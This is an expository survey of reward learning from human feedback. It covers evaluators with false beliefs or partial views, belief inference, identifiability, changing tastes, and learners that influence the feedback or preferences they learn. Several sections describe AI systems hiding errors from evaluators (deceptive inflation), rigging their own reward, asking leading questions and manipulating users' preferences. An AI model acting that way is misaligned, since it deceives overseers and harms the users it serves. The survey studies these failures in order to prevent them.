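If the person giving feedback has correct beliefs, learning advantages in place of rewards does no harm. Marklund and Van Roy, extending results by Knox and colleagues, show that this substitution preserves the ranking of policies. It is a case of potential shaping, with the value function as the potential Φ. But the shaping terms come from the transitions she expects, and they cancel only if the world follows those transitions.

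A learner that assumes partial return can infer the wrong rewards even when people's value estimates are accurate. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5, but clips of the first action mostly end in a state worth 1 and clips of the second in a state worth −1. People will usually prefer the clips of the first action, and if the data contain enough such pairs, the learner will give that action the higher reward. What it learns depends on which clips the developers happened to pair.

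### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that if her comparisons satisfy two axioms, they reveal her goals. Both axioms concern her preferences among probability distributions over infinite sequences of states and actions.

The first axiom requires that some reward function represent these preferences. She prefers one future to another when its expected total reward is higher as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect, she prefers the future with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one that gains more reward along the way.

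The second axiom links clips to futures. It requires that a single policy and a single set of transition probabilities describe how she imagines things will continue after any clip. She prefers one clip to another exactly when, with both clips continued in this way, she prefers the future that starts with the first. She may be wrong about how things will continue, but in the world she imagines, the effects of a clip must eventually fade, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state is the same wherever the clip ended.

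Given these axioms, the bootstrapped returns of some pair (r, V) reproduce all her comparisons. For any such pair, the reward r alone correctly ranks infinite futures for her.

To see why false beliefs do not spoil the reward, let r̄ be the average reward per step that she imagines in the long run. The worth of a clip to her is then

Σ (r(s_t, a_t) − r̄) + V(s_T)

where V is how much the future from the final state will exceed that average in total. Her beliefs enter only through r̄ and V. Because the effects of a clip fade, r̄ is the same constant for every state, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change her ranking of infinite futures. V depends only on the final state, so it cancels when two clips end in the same one. Her choices between such clips depend on the reward alone.

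These choices must also determine how large the rewards are, not just their order. To show that they do, the proof compares two long clips, one that repeats a single state–action pair and one that mixes the best and worst pairs. If the single pair's reward lies 60 per cent of the way from the worst to the best, she will prefer the clip that repeats it to a mixture that contains the best pair half the time, but not to one that contains it 70 per cent of the time. The frequencies in the mixture act as the probabilities of a lottery, so the learner can recover the reward, up to the choice of zero and unit, even from someone who never makes an error in choosing.

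However, the proof allows any sequence of states and actions as a clip, including some that could never happen. For example, she might have to judge a clip of a robot jumping repeatedly between opposite corners of the grid.

### Two simulated evaluators

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated evaluators. Both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, which earns 1 per step, while every other cell earns 0. Both expect the robot to get closer to the corner with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise to stay put. Only the second believes the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the other side, so it assigns a high value to all the corners.

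The evaluators compared random clips of length 3 and chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with bootstrapped return as the score. To make the task harder, the researchers removed the pairs of clips that ended in the same state. The learner recovered the same reward from both evaluators. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 for each cell of a very small grid, to bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.1 on a scale where the learned rewards run from 0 to 1.

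Learning slowed when the researchers multiplied the first evaluator's values by 2, 4 or 8, and it sped up when all clips ended in the same state, especially if the values were large. This is because, under the formula, a difference in reward is easier to detect from the evaluator's choices when the clips end in the same state. If one such clip contains 1 more reward than another, the evaluator picks it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the rewards were equal. If its final state is also worth 5 more, the extra reward raises the figure only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent.

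The evaluators in the experiment were constructed to follow the bootstrapped-return model, so it shows that the method works when the model is right but doesn't test whether people follow the model. The learner still finds the right reward if people judge by partial return instead, because partial return is bootstrapped return with V set to zero everywhere. (Such people violate the second axiom as stated, but Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious state to the model.) However, all three learning models fail if people judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs.

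Knox and colleagues' finding that regret beats partial return does not show whether regret also beats bootstrapped return, which might itself beat partial return. Clips with different starting points would provide a better test. For example, one clip could show a chess player in a lost position finding the best defence, and another could show a player in a winning position making a small mistake but keeping a winning position. Cumulative advantage favours the first clip, while bootstrapped return favours the second. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would let their model cover one version of regret as well.

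The axioms also hold her beliefs fixed while she watches the clips. But a clip of the robot bumping into the left wall is good evidence that the grid does not wrap around, and an attentive evaluator would change her mind. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling a person who is uncertain about the transitions and learns from each clip, but they leave this to future work.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

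So far the evaluator has been wrong about the future but has seen everything in the clip. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who see only part of what happens. Suppose an AI system installs software, and the evaluator sees only the log. One policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and reports an error otherwise. Another succeeds 70 per cent of the time and hides all errors. If she takes a clean log to mean success, she will give the first policy an average score of 0.8 and the second an average of 1. Training on her ratings then teaches the system to hide errors.

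Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, where a system gives up some real performance to make a better impression, for example by spending time writing elaborate logs that serve only to reassure her.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains that Lang and colleagues consider a reward model that reads the full record during training, although the evaluator saw only part of it. The paper's simplest remedy is to train the reward model on only what she saw. The model then receives the same information she used for her ratings, and it might learn that clean logs are good because they usually mean working software. The developers can then show it full records and hope that it gives a low score to a failed installation with a clean log. The paper says only that this generalisation is possible in theory.

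Its more general method models her beliefs explicitly. It assumes that her ratings depend on certain features of what happened. One map gives the features actually present in each full record, and another gives the features she believes are present after each observation. The learner uses the second map to infer from her ratings how much she values each feature, then uses those values and the first map to score full records. Suppose the only feature is whether the software works, and she thinks it works with probability 0.9 after a clean log and 0.1 after an error. If she rates clean logs at 0.9 and errors at 0.1, working software must be worth 1 to her and broken software 0. The learner can then give the two policies their true scores of 0.8 and 0.7. But someone has to supply her probabilities, and an error in them would lead to an error in the learned reward.

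*RLHS* (2025) treats incomplete views and mistaken forecasts as versions of one problem, arguing that RLHF goes wrong wherever evaluators are very uncertain about what they are seeing or what will happen next. It proposes simulating the consequences of a system's behaviour and asking evaluators for feedback in hindsight. This reduces the need to model evaluators' forecasts but makes the feedback depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

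The learner may also have incomplete information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives the example of a language model that observes a user's text and clicks but not her goals, beliefs or mood. A reward model that uses only the current observation cannot distinguish two situations that look the same on the screen. In the paper's method, the learner uses the history and a learned world model to estimate the probability of each hidden state, and fits the reward to those estimates. Whether this improves the reward depends partly on how accurate the estimates are, so errors in the world model can still affect it.

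### Learning beliefs from actions

A learner that sees only a person's actions has less information than one that sees her compare clips, because her actions show what she tried to do but not whether she was happy with the result.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this by first watching people at tasks whose goals are known. They use the Boltzmann model of choice, with the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

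Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

and T is how she believes the world responds to her actions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes T to be the true transitions and looks for R. Reddy and colleagues start from a known R and look for T. Once they have it, they can use it to infer her goals in new tasks.

The learner needs to see a user act on several known tasks to infer her beliefs, because with only one task, any behaviour fits the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain her actions towards different goals, which rules out that belief. The learner can also assume that her beliefs are not too far from the truth. In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward from a user with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs learned by this method. A method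 that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this one.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known goals. People played as if they underestimated gravity, and the method learned that they expected a slower game than the real one. A program then used those beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go, and chose the thruster that would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

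This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs are useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Someone who knows how fast the craft falls but cannot press the keys quickly enough might play in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version. The method also assumes that beliefs do not change with practice, and in the continuous tasks it described them with at most seven numbers.

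Often nobody knows the person's goals in any task. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate beliefs and rewards together. If someone keeps pushing a locked door, she may enjoy pushing it or may expect it to open, and her actions alone cannot separate the two. Their method therefore includes a prior on how accurate her beliefs are. It looks for the reward and believed transitions P̂ that maximise the average of

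log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

over the recorded steps. The first term measures how well they explain her actions, and the second how well her supposed beliefs predict what actually happened next. A large λ means that the learner trusts her to know how the world works.

They compared several values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid where the expert travels to the top right corner. The true reward, expressed as a probability over target cells, puts all its weight on that corner. The method put 0.43 there with λ at 0.5 and 0.41 with λ at 10. With λ at 0.001 it put only 0.21 there, and the believed transitions included impossible diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. The learner therefore explained the expert's actions partly by attributing optimistic beliefs to the expert. A two-step method that first fixed the world model put 0.36 on the corner.

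The paper's two algorithms beat the alternatives in six of nine settings on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. With a large λ, the method learns a pessimistic world model where it has no data, which keeps the policy from relying on optimistic guesses about unfamiliar states.

But these experts were competent, so it was right to trust their beliefs. If the woman at the locked door expects it to open, a learner with a large λ concludes that she enjoys pushing. Wei and colleagues say their prior eases the ambiguity only "to some extent", and they leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

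### Can behaviour reveal goals at all?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this difficulty is fundamental. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including her false beliefs, biases and skill. Knowing exactly what she would do in every situation isn't enough to identify the pair, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

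The sensible account of the walker with the umbrella is that she wants to stay dry and plans well, but her behaviour also fits stranger accounts. Her reward could be zero, with a planner that makes her carry umbrellas regardless of what she wants. She could be rewarded for each act she performs and plan only one step ahead. Or she could want to get soaked, with a planner that always picks the worst way to achieve its goal. Unlike the reward ambiguities in the last section, this ambiguity may remain after any number of observations in new environments, because the same accounts can be extended to whatever she does there.

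When theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits her behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd accounts are almost as simple as the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner in the sensible account adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

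They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how irrational she is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. It would also depend on contestable judgments of what is rational, which people sometimes change when they hear an argument. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, the sensible account is no simpler than the absurd ones.

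Physics may seem to be a counterexample to this argument. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they find the usual division even though writing the starting conditions into the laws would add little complexity. But they may rely on more than simplicity to find it. The comparison would also help with people only if a brain contains something like a reward and a planner, so that the shortest description of its behaviour has to include them.

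A better response is to accept the result and ask how much one has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) propose that the analyst fix some features of the decision-maker and estimate the rest. They accept that this requires assumptions, but these can be weaker than perfect rationality. For example, a model of a doctor could allow for bias in how she updates her beliefs.

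The methods above all make assumptions of this kind. Reddy and colleagues assume they know the goal in some tasks. Wei and colleagues make an assumption about how accurate the expert's beliefs are. Marklund and Van Roy have more informative data, but they still assume a person picks the clip she prefers more often than not. If she reliably picked the clip she liked less, their learner would recover the opposite of her reward.

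Economists have long made a stronger assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs are correct. When a person's choices look random, economists usually assume that she has considered something the analyst cannot see rather than made a mistake. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still count identification among the basic challenges in both economics and machine learning.

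How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish preferences about cars to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel. The study found that the change could make most people better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. If buyers in such a model underestimated how much they would spend on fuel, the model would underestimate how much they dislike spending money on it. It might still predict their purchases well, but its estimate of how well off they are would be wrong. A system that acts on a person's behalf needs an accurate estimate of how well off that person is.

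### People whose beliefs follow their values

All of this assumes that people have beliefs and values that a good enough method could separate. The AI company Conjecture doubts this in its post *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023). Its main example is politics, where people tend to deny new evidence that they feel threatens their values, or examine it more harshly than they otherwise would. On this view, it is a stereotype to describe people as having a world model, separate values, and a decision procedure that combines them.

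The example shows that values can influence beliefs, but the two can still be separate. Someone who thinks a new bridge will fail because her opponents built it still has a forecast about the bridge and a wish about traffic. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem allows for this because it requires only that she imagine the same future after every clip, however she came to imagine it. Her comparisons would break the second axiom if she expected things to go well after any clip that showed her own side in charge and badly after an otherwise identical clip that showed her opponents in charge.

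Motivated beliefs are a more serious problem for Reddy and colleagues' approach, which learns a person's beliefs in some tasks and uses them in others. A driver may judge traffic accurately on an ordinary commute but badly on a road whose toll she opposes. If the method treats her as equally accurate on both, it will wrongly infer from her bad forecast about the toll road that she dislikes driving on it.

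A learner could check whether a person's wishes influence her forecasts by asking for the same forecast when she has a stake in the answer and when she does not, or by paying her for accuracy. If her forecasts stay the same, the learner can reasonably use them to interpret her choices. If they shift with what she wants to be true, the learner has to model that influence, which means inferring even more from the same choices.

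## Changes of taste over time and learners that influence them

People's tastes can change while a system is learning them, and the system may be one of the causes. A learner that serves someone for years has to work out whether a new choice means she has learned something or now wants something different. If her tastes have changed, the learner also has to decide whether to serve the old ones or the new ones. Economists first encountered both problems when studying people who make plans and then abandon them.

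### Plans that people expect to abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described someone who plans her spending and later departs from the plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. She does this because she discounts benefits by their distance from the present. Suppose she weights benefits now at 1, those a year away at 0.6 and those two years away at 0.5. She has a savings bond that she can cash next year for something worth 10 to her, or the year after for something worth 14. Today, waiting is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7 and cashing early is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she plans to wait. A year later, cashing the bond is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so she cashes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns but the series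 does not.

Strotz proved that she is certain to keep to her plans only if the weight she gives a benefit t years away is kᵗ, for some constant k. The weight then falls by the same proportion each year, so she compares 10 with 14k whenever she considers the choice.

Now suppose she must give up 6.5 units of enjoyment today to buy the bond. If she is naive, she expects to wait, values the bond at 7 and buys it. She then cashes it early, which is worth only 6 by her original weights. Strotz calls such people "spendthrifts". If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will cash it early and doesn't buy it. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. If she can commit herself, she buys a bond that nobody can cash early. As an example of commitment, Strotz described having his university spread his salary over twelve months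 instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

In Strotz's model, tastes shift merely because time passes. In Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict, they shift because of what the person does. She would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would least like to become addicted. But once she has tried it, she will prefer to continue. A naive person tries the drug and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one never starts.

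Someone who tries a new dish may also behave differently afterwards, but she endorses in advance her plan to order it again if she likes it. The potential addict does not endorse continuing if she gets hooked. In dynamic choice theory, this difference in advance approval separates expected information from an expected change of taste. A person who expects only information already approves of the choice she will make after each thing she might learn.

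### Why free information cannot hurt

A person who expects only to learn has no reason to tie her own hands, and no reason to avoid learning. I. J. Good published a short proof of the second point in 1967. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that appeared long after his death, had already proved it. If e stands for a possible result of an observation and a for an act, then

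Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) = max EU(a)

where each maximum is over the acts. On the left, she picks the best act for each result. In the middle, she has to pick one act for all results, which cannot be better on average. The last step holds because the expected utility of an act today is the average of what it will be after each result.

The walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.3 and can look for clouds before she leaves. Without looking, her best option is to leave the umbrella at home, which is worth 0.7. If she looks, she has a 0.42 chance of seeing clouds, in which case she takes the umbrella and gets 0.6. Otherwise she leaves it at home and gets 1 if it stays dry, and the chance that it is both clear and dry is 0.49. Looking is therefore worth 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.742. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result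 to Jeffrey conditioning, so it also covers a glimpse of something that might be a cloud.

The last step fails if her tastes will change, because she evaluates her later choices by today's utilities but will make them by different ones. That is why the potential addict would pay to avoid a free sample. However, refusing free information does not prove that someone expects her tastes to change. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the observation does not affect how good the outcomes are. It fails for a reader who avoids finding out how a detective novel ends because knowing would spoil the book, even if she expects her tastes to stay the same.

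The last step also assumes that she will update by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, connect this assumption to keeping plans. Dynamic consistency requires that if two acts differ only when an event E happens, a person who prefers one of them beforehand still prefers it once she learns E. They keep all of Savage's axioms except the one that lets her ignore states where two acts agree, and show that a dynamically consistent person must then update by Bayes' rule.

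Before looking at the sky, a walker thinks clouds with rain are exactly as likely as clouds without rain, so she is indifferent between a prize in the first case and the same prize in the second. If she sees clouds, Bayes' rule requires her to put the probability of rain at 0.5, which keeps her indifferent as long as her tastes stay the same. If she now prefers the bet on rain, she may have updated incorrectly, or the prize may have become more valuable to her in the rain. Her departure from the plan is evidence that one of these happened, but it doesn't show which.

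### Expected future credence

Bayes' rule also limits how a person can expect her own beliefs to change. Multiplying her credence in H after each possible result by the probability of that result, and adding up, gives

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

A planner's expected future credence must equal her present credence. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that most residents want a new park, and she commissions a survey that will move her to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so the survey meets this condition. If she is certain that a lobbyist's presentation will move her to 0.9, the presentation does not meet it. Either she already has reason to be at 0.9, or she thinks the presentation will change her mind by something other than evidence.

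The same test applies to a utility that someone is unsure about. The diner who gave a 0.4 chance to liking a new dish valued it at −0.2. After trying it, she will value it at 1 or −1, and the average of these, weighted by her current probabilities, is still −0.2. If she instead expects that after ten dinners she will certainly value it at 1, whatever she thinks of it now, she expects to acquire a taste.

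A change can pass the test without being learning. If a hypnotist tosses a coin and leaves the planner at 0.9 or 0.1 depending on how it lands, the planner's expected credence is 0.5, but the coin has nothing to do with the park. The survey meets a stricter condition, which is that her new credence equals the probability that most residents want the park, given that she ends up with that credence. If the survey favours the park 80 per cent of the time when most residents want one and 20 per cent of the time when they don't, that probability is 0.8 when she ends up at 0.8. When the hypnotist leaves her at 0.9, it is still 0.5.

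The average must also use the person's own expectations. A teacher who knows the answer to a question can predict which way a pupil's credence will move, but the pupil cannot, so there is nothing wrong with the lesson. Likewise, a hundred planners who all move from 0.5 to 0.8 after a survey favours the park may all have updated correctly. An observer who tests people's updating by averaging over many cases has to assume that those people knew how often each result would occur.

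### What choices reveal about changing tastes

A person who knows her own expectations can tell learning from a change in taste, but the two are much harder to distinguish from outside. Suppose someone books a restaurant today and will order tomorrow. Lentils will be worth 1 to her, and fish will be worth 3 or −1 with equal chances. A menu with only fish or only lentils is worth 1. A menu with both is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so she would give up as much as 1 to keep both options open. Her preference for the longer menu is the same whether she is waiting for a report on mercury in the fish, which would be learning, or doesn't know what she will be in the mood for, which would be a change in taste.

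David Kreps worked out in 1979 which rankings of menus fit this kind of account. A longer menu must never be worse than a shorter one, and if adding a dish to a menu doesn't help, adding it to a longer version of the same menu mustn't help either. The person then ranks menus as if she expected one of several states to occur and would pick the best dish in each:

Value of a menu = Σ P(s) × max U(dish, s)

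The states are part of the explanation, and the observer never sees them. They can stand for facts about the fish or for moods. The probabilities are not unique either, for the same reason they aren't with state-dependent utilities.

People pay to remove options as well as to keep them. Strotz thought that people would commit themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, because this uncertainty makes options valuable. Paying to remove an option is better evidence of an expected change of taste than paying to keep one, because expecting to learn new information is not by itself a reason to remove an option.

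Even when a person's tastes change, her choices may not show it. Suppose she has £210 to spend over three years and discounts with Strotz's weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5. Her utility is logarithmic, so she divides money in proportion to the weights. At first she plans to spend £100, £60 and £50. A year later she has £110 left and divides it in the ratio of 1 to 0.6, which gives £68.75 and £41.25. She has abandoned her plan, but she spends exactly what a sophisticated planner with the same changing weights would spend, and what a person with fixed weights of 1, 0.6875 and 0.4125 would spend. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give two general conditions under which naive and sophisticated choices agree and a fixed utility represents both. An observer would have to ask about her plans to find out that they had changed.

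Economists also study choices that look random from outside. In Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki's model of dynamic random utility, a person's utility varies from one period to the next, and she chooses what is best by her current utility, taking her future choices into account. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) describes an important special case in which she is learning about a fixed but unknown utility. Her utility in each period is then her current estimate, so the average of her possible estimates for the next period must equal her current one.

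Even with this restriction, learning can explain a choice that will probably reverse. Suppose she orders fish today and there is a 90 per cent chance that she will order lentils tomorrow. This could be learning, even though it looks like a change of taste. Fish could be worth 1 more than lentils by today's estimate, and tomorrow she could find that it is worth 1 less, with probability 0.9, or 19 more, with probability 0.1. The average is 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1, which matches today's estimate. If the observer sees only which dish she picks, learning can be ruled out only when the reversal is certain to happen. The observer could offer her lotteries to test whether 19 is plausible, but this works only if the prizes keep the same value from day to day.

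Data can still show that something is changing. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) found that a fixed utility for each person failed to explain behaviour in their application, while a model in which each person draws a utility every period could. This is evidence against a fixed utility, but it doesn't show whether new information or new tastes produced the draws.

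### Learners that choose what they learn

An artificial learner can apply the expected-credence test to itself, because its designers can inspect its probabilities. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies the test to agents that learn a reward while acting on it. Such an agent can affect the feedback that determines its reward, and some rewards are easier to earn than others.

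They describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations, P(R | h). The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function

Σ P(h | policy) × Σ P(R | h) × R

is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. This is the expected-credence test with reward functions in place of a single hypothesis. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ settles how probable each reward is, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in:

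P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever answer the parent gives. Being a banker earns a reward of 10, and being a doctor earns 1. Whether the child can rig the result depends on what it believes about the parents.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
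|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either parent reveals it. When the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward by choosing which parent to ask. When the child can't predict either answer, its choice of parent can't change the average reward it learns. But if the parents happen to disagree, the reward still depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the environment determines it.

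Unpredictability is weak protection, as another of their cases shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. However, the agent will always make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

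Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker form of the converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. This offers limited reassurance, because the two processes lead to the same behaviour and the uninfluenceable one may involve very odd rewards. For the middle row of the table, the matching process gives one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents favour banking. Designers therefore still have to make sure that the fact an uninfluenceable process learns is the right one.

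They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when its rewards can be relabelled so that the agent accepts a result that is worse under every reward it might learn. Suppose the mother will answer "banker", the father will answer "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both rewards. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor scores 1.

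In a simulated grid, an agent could fetch money, worth 10 under a banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under a doctor's. Each step subtracted 0.1. When the agent knew that both parents would answer "doctor", it avoided them, so its reward function stayed an equal mixture of the two. It then went for the money, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have given it, fetching the money was worth −0.1 and fetching the stethoscope was worth 0.9.

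Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by doing so, because its own note is no evidence of what that person would have written. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, and the agent that used it went straight for the stethoscope.

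The method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must specify a sensible default in advance, and the agent must be able to estimate what would have happened under that default. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for anyone who wants to be able to correct a system after switching it on.

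### Why a fixed world model does not prevent rigging

A learner can rig its reward even if its world model stays fixed and feedback changes only the reward, and a more accurate world model makes rigging easier. In the last row of the table, the child is already certain of the environment, so its world model never changes. It rigs its reward by using that model to predict what each parent will say.

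The problem can also arise when a learner treats the reward as an unknown fact about a person, if its reward module and world model make different assumptions about what determines her answers. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to a user preferring short summaries. When asked neutrally, she reports her preference correctly 80 per cent of the time, so a "yes" should raise the probability to 0.8 and a "no" should lower it to 0.2. When asked "You'd like it short, wouldn't you?", she says yes 90 per cent of the time whatever she prefers. The world model has learned this, but the reward module treats every answer as a reply to the neutral question.

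With the neutral question, the system's expected future credence is 0.5. With the leading question, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If short summaries are easier to write well, the system has an incentive to ask the leading question. It would lose this incentive if the reward module also accounted for the fact that the leading question gets a "yes" regardless of the user's preference, since the answer would then leave its credence at 0.5. The incentive therefore depends on whether the learner accounts for its own influence on the feedback. A cut between the modules doesn't determine this, because it controls only whether feedback can revise the world model.

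### People whose rewards change

In that example, the question affected the user's answer but not what she wanted. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems that affect what people want. They extend the Markov decision process so that each step starts from a state s and the person's "cognitive state" θ. The transition probabilities cover both, so the system's actions can change θ as well as s. Each θ has its own reward function, and two reward functions may score the same step differently.

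Carroll and colleagues' main example is a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he scores this exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he scores it at 100, and would want it to continue even if he later stopped believing them. No policy is best by both his original and his later scores. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose in such cases.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
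|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she then is | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for the whole history | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Cannot help her improve on that course, and can still change her |
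| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, if the system leaves the course of her views unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Permits quick manipulation and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer selects | Requires a moral judgement, and can still change her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

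Under real-time reward, Bob's first exposure reduces the total by 100 and each later one adds 100, so the total is positive by the third step. Under final reward, even a single exposure increases the total, because only the converted Bob's preferences count. Initial reward protects him from conversion if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer and then has doubts, the system will convert him back.

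A system that ignores changes in someone's reward can still have an incentive to cause them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, with a reward of −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him.

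Current methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems trained on clicks use something like real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, since people judge a response after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have influenced them. Learning someone's reward once and then training against it over long conversations would resemble initial reward. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, these analogies use simplified versions of the methods. They also don't measure how much any system changes its users.

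Shortening the period over which a system plans removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where the system can make one irreversible change that allows a higher average reward afterwards, real-time reward always favours the change if the system plans far enough ahead. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later, while planning further ahead may prevent this.

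Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every θ and how each one changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. But θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so some of the disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves may be factual. If Bob's conversion consists of coming to believe something false, a designer could ask what he would want with accurate beliefs, and the later Bob's approval would count for little. Derek's case is harder because his feelings about being a poet change, and he has made no mistaken forecast about happiness that anyone could correct. Separating beliefs from utilities would therefore resolve some of these cases but not others. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so the formal model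 does not distinguish education from indoctrination.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which avoids choosing between selves. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It also requires that no other policy meeting this condition be better under some of those reward functions and worse under none. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that such robustness makes alignment trivial unless one adds a view about which preference changes are good. It also objects that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The first objection is fair, and Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about how conservative their proposal is. The second is a reason to look for a standard of acceptable influence, but it doesn't supply one.

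*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, where values also drift between generations and spread through social networks. It cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems shape people's preferences over time.

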